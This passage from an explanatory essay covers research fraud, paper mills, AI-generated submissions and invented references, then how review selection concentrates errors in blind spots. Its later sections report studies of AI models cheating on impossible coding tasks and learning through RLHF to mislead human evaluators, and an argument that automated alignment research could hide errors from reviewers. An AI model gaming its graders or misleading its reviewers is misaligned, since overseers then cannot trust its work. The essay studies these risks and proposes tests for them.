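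Carlisle considers his results representative of most journals. Ioannidis extrapolated them to trial registries and estimated that the seven countries alone had registered almost 90,000 false trials. The estimate rises to between 200,000 and 300,000 if most trials in those countries were never registered. Both figures depend on very small numbers, such as seven out of seven trials from Egypt, and on the assumption that one specialist journal's submissions resemble trials in general.

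### Frauds that nobody has found

All these cases and tests share a bias, because researchers can study only the frauds that somebody detected. Schön reused curves, and many zombie trials contained copied blocks of spreadsheet cells. Fabricators who avoid such mistakes are less likely to appear in any study of fabrication. Ioannidis writes that Carlisle "caught the obvious mess, the uneducated sloppiness", and suggests that fraud may look rarer in the United States and Europe partly because people there hide it better.

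A made-up example shows how strong the bias can be. Suppose 80 of 100 fabricators are careful and 20 are clumsy, and investigators catch 2% of the careful ones and half of the clumsy ones. They would catch about 12 people, 10 of them clumsy. Anyone who studied those 12 would conclude that most fabricators are clumsy, when 80% are careful.

The known cases are also unusually prominent. Schön and Obokata claimed discoveries that many laboratories wanted to use, so other scientists tried to reproduce them and, when they couldn't, read the papers closely. A modest, plausible invented result attracts less attention, and if it happens to be true, replication will support it.

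Estimates of fabrication rates differ widely for the same reason. Bik and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 18 surveys in which 1.9% of researchers admitted to having altered or invented data at least once. They also note that journals had retracted only 0.017% of the articles in PubMed, a large medical database, by May 2016. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one is a share of researchers and the other a share of papers, and many retractions have nothing to do with fabrication. Still, the gap suggests that most fabricated papers have not been retracted.

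Because the tests are public, fabricators can run GRIM and statcheck on their own manuscripts before submitting them. They can also write a short program that simulates each patient, with realistic variation and a few missing values, to avoid repeated blocks and impossible numbers. An investigator would probably need evidence from outside the data file, such as hospital records or interviews with the patients, to expose this kind of fraud.

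## Paper mills, AI-written submissions and corrupted reviewing

Schön fabricated results for his own papers, whereas a paper mill is a business that produces fraudulent papers in bulk and sells authorship of them, often to researchers and doctors who need publications to advance their careers. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% of respondents said they had bought or sold papers, let someone else write one for them, or written one for someone else.

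### How a paper mill works

Some mills advertise openly. The Russian company International Publisher began posting offers on a website in December 2018. A typical offer lists the paper's topic, the number of authorship slots for sale, their price, the journal's field and ranking, and a rough publication date, according to *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021). Buyers learn the journal's name only after they pay. Retraction Watch's *Revealed* (2021) counted 2,353 titles on the site with 8,928 slots, or nearly four per paper. *BuyTheBy* (2026), a collection of 18,710 advertisements from paper mills, cites earlier investigations that found slots priced from $20 to €5,000.

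Mills save work by reusing material. Richardson and colleagues collected reports of duplicated images from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and linked any two papers that shared an image. They kept only groups of at least 30 linked papers, which left 2,213 papers in 20 groups, the largest with 622. Within these groups, papers that shared images tended to appear at about the same time and with the same publishers. A mill that wrote a batch of papers from one set of images and placed them together would produce this pattern. Journals had retracted only 34% of the papers.

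A referee who sees only one paper from a batch cannot notice such duplicates, just as referees could not notice many of Schön's reused curves. Other signs are obvious to any specialist. Mills sometimes copy text and run it through translation software, which turns technical terms into what researchers call tortured phrases. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian research magazine, gives the example of "big data" becoming "colossal information". A computer scientist who read that would almost certainly object, so papers like this probably reached print without a careful reading by any specialist. Richardson and colleagues found at least seven series of engineering conferences that published unusually many such papers at every meeting for three years or more.

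Mills also seem to prefer certain subjects. Among papers on microRNAs (short molecules that help control genes) and cancer, the yearly retraction rate peaked at about 4%, compared with about 0.1% for papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. Published corrections were about equally common in both, which suggests that readers had checked both literatures to a similar degree. The difference may exist because a study of one molecule in one cancer makes a convenient template, like the one behind Bohannon's hoax papers.

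Brokers such as the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA) place the papers in journals. ARDA lists journals in which it guarantees publication, and Richardson and colleagues found from archived copies of its website that the list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Many articles in these journals had nothing to do with the journal's subject, such as one about roasting hazelnuts in a journal on HIV care. Scopus, a database that many universities use to decide which publications count, later dropped 13 (33%) of the 39 Scopus journals on ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5% of its journals overall. Unlike the grievance studies hoaxers, who adapted their papers to the judges, ARDA changed judges by removing a group of the dropped journals from its list in May 2021 and adding new ones.

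### Counting suspected papers

Richardson and colleagues collected 32,786 suspected paper mill papers. They counted a paper as suspected if it was on a list compiled by experts who look for unexpected similarities between papers, or if screening software had found tortured phrases in it. They did not require a journal to have confirmed fraud. They then compared how fast different kinds of papers were increasing. The yearly rates below are calculated from their doubling times.

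| | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 15 years | 5% |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 21% |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 23% |
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 59% |

Growth of 59% a year cannot last long, since it would multiply the number of mill papers by about a thousand in 15 years. Richardson and colleagues also based the trend on papers published up to about 2020 and extrapolated from there. Those papers predate tools like ChatGPT, so the present rate could be higher or lower.

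Some of the growth may come from better detection. If mills' real output and the share of it that investigators found both doubled every three years, the number of suspected papers would double every 18 months. Richardson and colleagues accept that fraud on this scale may always have existed and only recently come to light. However, investigators often take years to find a fraudulent paper, so counts for recent years are too low, which understates recent growth.

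Estimates of the total are just as uncertain. *Identifying Fabricated Networks within Authorship-for-Sale Enterprises* (2024) cites an estimate that mills write 2% of all journal submissions, while Richardson and colleagues note that some publishers suspect up to one in seven. The two figures are compatible, because the first is an average across all fields and the second comes from the worst-affected publishers. Both count submissions, many of which journals reject. But if mills wrote even 2% of the 5.6 million papers published in 2020, that would be about 113,000 papers in one year, more than three times the whole collection of suspected ones. Richardson told Retraction Watch in *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025) that investigators were detecting only "a tiny, tiny fraction of the problem".

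Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected paper-mill papers that Richardson and colleagues could match to a large publication database. Journal Metrics (2026), a website about publishing, describes a smaller check by journalists at Nature, who matched 53 published papers to mills' advertisements and found that journals had retracted five.

These numbers don't measure how often referees catch mill papers, because nobody knows how many they rejected, and some of the published ones may never have reached an honest referee.

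### Complicit editors and invented reviewers

PLOS ONE, a large open access journal, names the editor who handled each paper. Richardson and colleagues tested whether each of its 18,329 editors had accepted more papers that were later retracted than expected by chance, given the years the editor was active. They ran the same test on papers with comments on PubPeer, and also looked for authors whose papers went to flagged editors unusually often. In all, they flagged 45 editors, or 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30.2% of its 702 retracted ones. By these figures, the journal had retracted about 6% of the papers these editors handled, compared with less than 0.2% of the papers other editors handled.

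The contrast arises partly because Richardson and colleagues selected most of these editors for their retractions or PubPeer comments. Journals also tend to retract in batches, so once PLOS ONE investigated a group of editors, it probably examined their papers more closely than other people's. And a careless editor whom mills had learned to target could look the same in the data as a corrupt one. The evidence of collusion is stronger for one group active between 2020 and 2023. Its members sent most of their own submissions to each other, and the journal retracted more than half of the articles they accepted, citing concerns about authorship, competing interests and peer review. Richardson and colleagues still could not tell whether this group involved a commercial mill or only an informal network.

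PLOS ONE may be no worse than other journals. Richardson and colleagues could study it because it publishes editors' names, and its head of publication ethics told Retraction Watch that the same problems affect the whole industry. Mills try to buy editors' help. *BuyTheBy* cites a 2024 investigation in which a mill had offered an editor $3,000 for every paper accepted.

Authors can also pose as their own referees. In 2014 the publisher SAGE retracted 60 papers from the Journal of Vibration and Control after its editor found 130 suspicious reviewer accounts. SAGE suspected that Chen Zhenyuan, a computer scientist in Taiwan, had invented the reviewers and used them to approve the papers. Chen said that typing errors during submission had created the accounts, and denied fabricating any data. Taiwan's science ministry concluded that peer review fraud had occurred and barred Chen from its grants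 for ten years.

If invented reviewers approved those 60 papers, no independent expert had a chance to miss anything, so the papers' acceptance is not evidence about experts' blind spots. The papers may even have been sound. Acceptance by a bribed editor isn't evidence about blind spots either. A mill paper that gets past an honest referee does provide such evidence, and some probably do get past, since referees take data on trust. But most journals keep their referees' reports confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a particular mill paper fooled its judges or had their help.

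### AI-written papers before human reviewers

Researchers have also submitted AI-written papers openly, which avoids this ambiguity. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes an idea, writes and runs the code, analyzes the results and writes the paper. With the organizers' permission, the team sent three of the system's papers to a workshop on negative results at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

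People selected the papers but did not edit them. The system produced about 40 ideas. The team chose three, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript from each set. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the workshop's acceptance rate as 70%, compared with 32% for the main conference, so one acceptance from three submissions was below the workshop's average.

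The reviewers judged the papers well. The team separately assessed its own papers and found one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. The reviewers accepted the same one. A paper written by an AI can still have value, and this one reported that its method had failed.

The reviewers seem to have missed several flaws, though. The paper reported a test of whether a neural network learned arithmetic better if training discouraged abrupt changes in its internal representations. When the team inspected the code, they found that about 57% of the test examples overlapped with the training examples, so a network could do well partly by memorizing. Reviewers could hardly have known this from the manuscript. But the paper also contained a misreading of one graph and a conclusion that another graph contradicted, and reviewers could have checked both graphs in the manuscript.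 These problems don't appear in the team's summary of the reviews or in the two reviews it reprinted. The third review may have raised them, but the reviewer did not give permission to publish it.

The team worried that readers would think the method acted on the network's "hidden states", when it acted on its inputs. One reviewer made this mistake in their summary and gave the paper its highest score.

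The experiment shows that reviewers could accept an AI-written paper with errors in it. But it used models from 2024, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so its success rate can't be used to estimate what current systems could achieve.

### References to papers that don't exist

Language models sometimes invent references. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, checked 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025 and found 100 invented references in 53 of them, about 1%. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that three to five reviewers had read each paper.

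Ansari sorted the references by what was wrong with them. Sixty-six were entirely made up, including the authors, title and journal. Another 27 mixed real and false details, such as a real group of authors with a title they never wrote. Four had a working link that led to a different paper, so a reviewer who clicked on it without reading further might have felt reassured. Two contained unfinished text, and one of these listed its author as "Firstname Lastname". Anyone could spot that without expertise, so it is good evidence that reviewers had not read the reference list closely.

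Language conferences have the same problem. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all papers from three of these conferences and their workshops in 2024 and 2025, and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference in the study.

An invented reference shows that the author did not check that part of the text, but it doesn't make the paper's results wrong. Most of the affected NeurIPS papers had only one or two, and an author may have used AI just to tidy the bibliography. These counts cover only accepted papers, so they don't measure how often reviewers catch invented references. When a reviewer did notice one, the paper may have been rejected, or the author may have removed the reference.

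Unlike fabricated data, an invented reference takes a reviewer only a minute or so to check, but a paper has many references. If one of 50 is invented and a reviewer looks up ten at random, the reviewer has a 20% chance of finding it. Five reviewers who did the same would have a 67% chance between them, but adding reviewers doesn't help if none of them looks anything up. Software can check the whole list, which is how GPTZero found the candidates that its staff then confirmed.

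Penalties may make authors more careful. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors now risk a one-year suspension from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, if their submission contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist.

### Volume and catch rates

AI also makes papers quicker to write. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and volunteer moderators, who screen submissions but do not referee them. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, including rejected papers. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

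Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the time volunteers can spare, when researchers with AI tools can now honestly get from a question to a result in days. Submissions also kept growing despite the limit, and arXiv received a record 42,152 that October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The total might have been higher without the limit, but a per-person limit only restrains the most prolific submitters and doesn't stop more people from submitting.

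More submissions could make referees worse, since qualified people are scarce and must either review more papers or leave them to someone less expert. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, looked for such a decline at ICLR, NeurIPS and a reviewing service for language conferences, all of which had grown rapidly. They measured how long each review was, how many points it made, and how often it asked for changes or referred to a specific part of the paper. They also had AI models rate how useful and well grounded the comments were. The typical review did not get consistently worse over the years.

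This is reassuring about reviewers' effort, but it doesn't show whether they catch fewer errors. A long, specific review can still miss a fatal flaw. Kuznetsov and colleagues also compared medians, which would hardly change if only the worst reviews deteriorated. Testing error detection directly would require planting the same kinds of errors in papers year after year, as the BMJ did over a shorter period.

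More paper mill submissions can do harm even if referees catch the same share of them. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 honest papers and 20 mill papers a year, and accepts 30% of the honest papers and 10% of the mill papers. It publishes 300 honest papers and two fraudulent ones, so 0.7% of its articles are fraudulent. If mills start sending 200 papers and the acceptance rates don't change, the journal publishes 20 of them, and the fraudulent share rises to 6%. If the extra work also made referees accept 20% of mill papers instead of 10%, the share would reach 12%.

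AI could increase the number of fraudulent papers faster than the number of honest ones, because a mill only has to produce a manuscript, while an honest author still has to do the research. Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, argues that the cost of producing one more fraudulent paper is falling toward zero while peer review remains expensive. At near-zero cost, a mill could make money even if journals rejected 19 of every 20 papers it submitted.

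## How selection concentrates errors where reviewers do not look

A rejection removes one flawed paper and gives its authors a reason to submit something different next time. Simple arithmetic shows how these effects change the mix of errors that reaches readers, and how better referees can reduce the number of bad papers while making the remaining ones harder to recognize.

### Survivors of one review

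Suppose each flawed submission has one type of flaw, and the journal rejects a paper whenever its referees notice the flaw. If type i makes up a share p_i of flawed submissions and has a catch rate c_i, its share of the flawed papers that get through is

p_i(1 − c_i) / Σ_j p_j(1 − c_j)

where the sum covers all types. A type's share grows if its catch rate is below the average for all flawed submissions, and shrinks if it is above.

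Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers on trials with the same weakness: staff could predict which treatment the next patient would get. In 500 of the papers, the methods section reveals this, and referees catch it 60% of the time. The other 500 say only that the assignment was random, and referees ask whether staff could predict it 10% of the time. Both rates are invented. If the journal rejects every paper whose weakness is caught, it accepts 200 from the first group and 450 from the second. The second group makes up 50% of the submissions but 69% of the accepted papers, although no author has changed anything.

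Extra referees strengthen the effect. With three independent referees, any of whom can sink a paper, B's share of the survivors rises to 92%.

### Hiding a flaw or fixing it

The journal has rejected 350 of the 1,000 papers, 300 with flaw A and 50 with flaw B. The final count depends on what their authors do before submitting them to a second journal with equally good referees.

| What the rejected authors do | Flawed papers accepted in total | Share with flaw B |
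|---|---|---|
| Give up | 650 | 69% |
| Resubmit the paper unchanged | 815 | 61% |
| Resubmit with flaw B | 965 | 79% |
| Correct flaw A; resubmit flaw B unchanged | 695 | 71% |

When authors simply resubmit rejected papers unchanged, more flawed papers get through, but the flaws are less concentrated in B because papers with flaw A get another chance. After five unchanged attempts, 96% of the flawed papers would be in print and B's share would have fallen back to 52%. The concentration grows when authors learn from the rejection, and whether that learning does harm depends on how hard it is to hide a flaw compared with fixing it.

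Suppose acceptance is worth 100 days of work to an author whose paper has flaw A. Rewriting the methods section takes one day and gives a 90% chance of acceptance, for an expected gain of 89 days. Rerunning the trial properly takes 40 days and also gives a 90% chance if referees wrongly reject 10% of sound papers, for an expected gain of 50 days. Resubmitting the paper unchanged gives an expected gain of 40 days. An author who cares only about acceptance will rewrite the methods section. That author would rerun the trial instead if referees caught flaw B half the time, or if the penalty for getting caught hiding a flaw were equivalent to 400 days of work. Many authors would rerun it anyway because they want to know whether the treatment works.

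Research on "strategic classification" examines how people respond to a decision rule they know about. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a firm that announces a passing score and applicants who can manipulate their score, improve their real qualifications or do nothing. Improvement is harder than manipulation but tends to raise the score more. Applicants just below the threshold can pass by manipulating their score, while those further away may need to improve. A firm that anticipates this sets a stricter threshold, and more applicants improve.

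That result is encouraging, but it depends on improvement raising the score more than manipulation does. In the example, the trial with the hidden flaw and the corrected trial both have a 90% chance of acceptance, so treating visible flaws more strictly would not favor fixing the flaw over hiding it.

A judge who can't observe quality directly may still encourage it. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) shows that a rule based only on a by-product of quality can lead people to improve, provided that improving is easier than faking the by-product. An oral examiner in French hears only a few answers, but learning French is easier than memorizing a reply to every possible question. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) likewise argues that some effort to score well is real self-improvement rather than gaming.

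### A sharper expert

Now suppose training raises the referees' catch rate for flaw A from 60% to 95% and leaves the rate for flaw B at 10%. If authors don't react, 25 papers with flaw A and 450 with flaw B get through the first journal. The total falls from 650 to 475, and B's share rises from 69% to 95%.

The two predictions are that expertise lowers the total amount of error and that it raises the share of the remaining error that lies in reviewers' blind spots. A literature with 475 flawed papers is better than one with 650, even if almost all of the 475 have a flaw that few readers would notice.

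The benefit disappears if authors adapt fully. When everyone with a flawed trial writes it up with flaw B, 900 of the 1,000 papers pass. The same 900 would have passed before the referees' training, because none of the papers has the flaw the referees learned to catch.

The gain can also disappear if only some authors adapt. If the training leads a fraction s of the authors with flaw A to switch to flaw B, the journal accepts 475 + 425s flawed papers, which exceeds the original 650 once about 41% of them switch. The training gives them a reason to switch, since the value of submitting flaw A unchanged drops from 40 days to 5. But it doesn't affect the choice between hiding (89 days) and fixing (50 days), because neither figure depends on the catch rate for flaw A.

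### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, said that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The popular version, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The trial example shows how this can happen. Suppose the journal also receives 1,000 sound papers and accepts 900 of them. Half of all submissions are then sound, compared with 58% of accepted papers (900 of 1,550), so readers learn something from acceptance. With the sharper referees, the figure rises to 65% if authors don't adapt. But if everyone who submits a flawed paper uses flaw B, the journal accepts 900 sound papers and 900 flawed ones, and readers learn nothing from acceptance. The referees are just as skilled as before, but they can no longer see a difference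 between sound and flawed papers.

Goodhart's law is a tendency, and how strongly it applies depends on how hard a flaw is to fix. If the rejected authors had found it easier to correct their trials, acceptance would have remained a useful measure.

### Poor methods without bad intentions

The mix of errors can shift even if no author responds to a rejection. Suppose new researchers copy the methods of accepted papers, so that each generation's submissions repeat the flaws that referees passed in the last. If the two flaws start out equally common, flaw B's share of flawed papers rises to 69%, 84%, 92%, 96% and 98% over five generations. The flawed share of all submissions, including the 1,000 sound papers, falls from 50% to about 34% over the same period. It hardly improves after that, because referees pass flaw B as often as sound work.

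The outcome is worse if flawed methods also produce more papers. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories that never cheat. Only 10% of the new hypotheses they test are true. Each laboratory starts with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect (its power) and has an effort level between 1 and 100. More effort means fewer false positives but fewer studies. Journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

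The table applies their formulas to three levels of effort, with power fixed at 80% and no replication.

| Effort | False-positive rate | True findings per 100 time steps | False findings per 100 time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (the starting level) | 5% | 5.0 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 20% | 6.1 | 13.8 |
| 1 (the minimum) | 67% | 8.0 | 60.0 |

A laboratory that cuts its effort from 75 to 15 publishes about two and a half times as many papers, but the share that are false rises from 36% to 69%. It also makes slightly more true discoveries, so its leader could have a productive career without suspecting a problem.

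At each time step in the simulation, one of the older laboratories closes and a successful one founds a new laboratory, which inherits the founder's methods with small random changes. Over a million steps, effort fell and the share of published findings that were false rose above half. When power could change but effort was fixed, laboratories ended up declaring every hypothesis true.

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, replication only slowed the decline in effort. A laboratory whose paper failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from publishing it, yet effort still eventually fell to its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications. Careless laboratories could score worse on average than careful ones, but the few that escaped detection had the highest scores and produced the most successors.

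For real-world evidence, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioral sciences, covering 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve despite decades of warnings from statisticians. The pattern fits their account, but it could also arise because larger samples are expensive and many researchers misunderstand power. Smaldino and McElreath call the empirical evidence inconclusive.

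One of their results depended on a programming mistake. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found that the original program ignored each laboratory's own replication rate and always used the starting value. In the corrected version, replication rises to nearly 100% of studies for a while, because careless replications are easy to publish, and then declines. Effort still falls, so the main conclusion stands. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have found the mistake.

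### Does review stop the decline?

The 2016 simulation did not let referees block false results. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection*, added referees who block a false result with a given probability. They found that better review reduced false results in the literature, but false-positive rates in the laboratories stayed high unless review was nearly perfect.

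Their assumptions explain why. As in the 2016 simulation, 10% of hypotheses are true, and every laboratory detects 80% of the true ones. Suppose referees block 90% of false findings and journals publish no negative results. A careful laboratory with a 5% false-positive rate publishes about 8.5 papers per 100 studies. A careless laboratory whose rate has risen to 100% publishes 17, nine of them false. Referees block 81 of its false findings, but it still publishes twice as many papers as the careful laboratory, so its methods spread.

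This model favors careful laboratories because it ignores the time that careful work takes. But it also assumes that the survival of a laboratory's methods depends on how many papers it publishes. Smaldino and colleagues got much better results when funders excluded the least rigorous laboratories, even with a lenient cutoff, although the researchers acknowledge that rigor is hard to measure.

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, question another assumption of the 2016 model, that a careful laboratory is no better than a careless one at choosing what to test. They let effort improve the choice of hypothesis, for instance through reading or building a theory. In one simulation, the chance that a hypothesis is true rises from 1% at minimum effort toward 25% at very high effort. A laboratory that cuts corners then tests more false hypotheses. As long as it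 still checks them fairly carefully, it gets fewer positive results to publish, so high effort can sustain itself.

Standards still collapsed when every laboratory had good hypotheses regardless of effort, each with a 25% chance of being true. Stewart and Plotkin also find that a field can still reach either the good or the bad outcome, depending on where it starts, how good its methods are and how much theory helps. The result counts against the claim that pressure to publish must ruin a field, but it doesn't show which outcome is likely in any particular field.

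### What the historical record shows

If pressure to publish has been lowering standards, biased results should have become more common as the pressure grew. The evidence is mixed, even on whether researchers now publish more. Smaldino and McElreath cite figures showing that biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research organization, averaged 12.5 papers in 2005 and 22 in 2013. But Fanelli and Larivière (2016), in *Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century*, studied more than 40,000 researchers and found no long-term rise in individual output after allowing for co-authorship. Competition for jobs may still have intensified, since the number of papers per person doesn't measure how many candidates apply for each post.

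Fanelli (2010), in *Do Pressures to Publish Increase Scientists' Bias?*, found more positive results in papers from US states that produce more academic papers per person, even after controlling for research spending per person. This is a correlation between states, and researchers in productive states may choose better hypotheses, as in Stewart and Plotkin's model.

Jerke, Velicu and colleagues (2025), in *Publication bias in the social sciences since 1959*, examined 12,340 test statistics from sixty years of the Quarterly Journal of Economics. They found that bias was already there decades ago, although they had expected it to have grown. Over time, the suspicious cluster of results moved from just past the 10% significance threshold to just past the 5% one. This looks more like adaptation to a new standard than a steady decline, although the journal's selection of papers could produce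 the same clusters.

Psychology seems to have improved recently. *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?* covers 240,355 articles from 2004 to 2024 and reports that typical p-values became markedly stronger in every subdiscipline. Strong p-values are harder to get by p-hacking. The trend is compatible with Smaldino and McElreath's model because the model describes what happens when incentives stay the same, and psychologists spent much of that period trying to change them.

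### AI-written research and its human reviewers

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute apply similar reasoning to AI in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They consider a plan in which AI agents take over alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Each generation of agents would help humans judge whether the next is safe. They argue that this judgment could be badly wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

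They are concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a laboratory test implies about a model's behavior in the real world. Training on human feedback favors research that looks correct to human judges. They argue that the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

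In the catch-rate model, selection changes p_i. Training makes approved kinds of answers more common, much as new laboratories copy the methods of successful ones, so the model's errors shift toward types with low catch rates. The total number of errors could still fall. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research that has passed human review could contain more errors than equivalent human research.

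They separately discuss "alien mistakes", errors unlike those humans make. Their example is an agent that writes a test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal, and saves it as "scheming_test.py". The model under test can read the filename and learn what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

Alien mistakes don't depend on optimization. A model could make them before anyone had graded its work, because it works differently from a person. In the catch-rate model they are new types of error, and they become blind spots only if reviewers overlook them. Some machine errors are glaring, like the paper mills' "colossal information". The remedies also differ, because reviewers can learn to look for a file name that gives the test away, but if training continues against the same reviewers, the model may shift to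 errors they haven't learned about.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI research to contain more shared errors, because agents may share parameters and training data. Suppose ten papers support the safety of a new model, and each has an independent 30% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. A reviewer could check each paper competently and still be far too confident that the model is safe. Agents can also produce research faster than people can read it, which leaves reviewers less time for each paper.

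The paper makes an argument rather than reporting an experiment. It cites cases of current models misbehaving, including tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks. These cases show that models sometimes seek a passing result instead of honestly reporting failure, but they don't show that errors concentrate where reviewers don't look. Bowkis and colleagues also say that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

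### Predictions that experiments could test

Researchers could take copies of a model from several stages of training on expert grades, find each copy's errors with a more reliable method, and show them to experts who had no part in the training. If training concentrates errors in blind spots, these experts should on average catch a smaller share of the errors from each later stage, even if the total number of errors falls. A steady catch rate would count against the argument, provided the tasks stayed equally difficult.

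A second experiment would improve the judges on one type of error and repeat the training. The share of other errors would rise in any case, so the experiment should count them instead. In the trial example, 450 papers with flaw B pass both before and after the referees' training if authors don't react. A rise above 450 would mean that authors were switching from one flaw to the other. A fall in flaw A with no increase in flaw B could mean either that authors were correcting flaw A or that referees were filtering out more papers with it. Checking the submissions before review would distinguish the two, because filtering doesn't change what authors submit.

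Researchers could also vary how much effort honest work takes. They could give one group of models a tool that checks calculations and withhold it from another. If the relative effort of correcting and hiding errors matters as much as it does in the theoretical model, the first group should correct more of its errors and the second should hide more, even with identical judges.

Experts might miss a model's errors because those errors are unlike human ones, or because training on human grades favored errors that graders miss. To test this, experts could review errors from a model that had never trained on human grades, mixed with human errors of similar severity. If they caught fewer of the model's errors, that would be evidence for the first explanation. If the gap appeared only after training on grades, the second would be the better explanation.

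All these tests need a way to tell which answers are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that specialists can judge easily and other people can't. A model could train on grades from non-specialists while specialists measured the real quality of its answers. They also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would show which deliberately hidden errors reviewers miss, though ordinary training might produce different ones.

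## What happens to models trained on expert grades

Training makes a model's answers more like the ones its graders approve, so the graders' preferences before training roughly predict what the model will learn from them.

### How people grade AI answers

In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three evaluators judged answers from four chatbots over three rounds. The questions covered news events, everyday problems such as a bus passenger's rights after a delay, and invented things such as a fictional summit. Evaluators gave more credit to answers that were dense or had many references, whether or not the references were credible or relevant. They also wanted detail that nobody had requested. One complained that a response was "too brief", although the researchers considered it clear and complete.

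This was a small, qualitative study, and the evaluators were communication researchers, not specialists in the subjects of the questions. But Oliveira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that users in general trust longer answers more, even when they are less accurate. A model can add length and references with almost no difficulty, so it can easily raise its score when a grader rewards them.

Specialists also disagree with each other. In the ClinAlign project, three physicians chose between pairs of answers and were unanimous on 55.2% of them. In the remaining cases two of the three still agreed, so any two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. Some of the disagreement was probably over answers of nearly equal quality, but a reward model fitted to one physician's choices would still partly learn that physician's taste.

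The reference answers that specialists write can be wrong too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, along with the physicists' own solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed at first to have failed several. When the team consulted the physicists again, they found that all but one of these apparent failures were due to subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. If Astra had made the same mistake as a physicist, it would have gone unnoticed because their answers would have matched.

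*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a larger audit of physics questions that experts wrote to test AI models. In one set, the auditors examined 98 questions on which the grader had rejected a model's answer. They attributed 86 of the rejections to errors in the benchmark, four to the grader and eight to the model. After they removed the faulty questions, the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, rose from 47% to 79%. In another set, 30 of the 50 questions contained errors.

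A faulty answer key does more harm as models improve. Suppose 5% of the reference answers are wrong, and a model's wrong answers never happen to match them. When the model is right half the time, only about 5% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct, but that share rises to 71% when the model is right 98% of the time. Training against the key would then mostly teach the model to repeat the experts' mistakes.

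### An early experiment with live evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes wrong answers harder to recognize. The models were small and are now several generations old.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students. They could consult the story, which would take about 15 minutes to read, but they had only three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

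Automated systems, rather than people, graded answers during training. For the reading task, a reward model trained on human ratings scored the answers. For programming, a program got full marks if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because students in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

| Wrong work that evaluators approved | Before training | After training |
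|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model built on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

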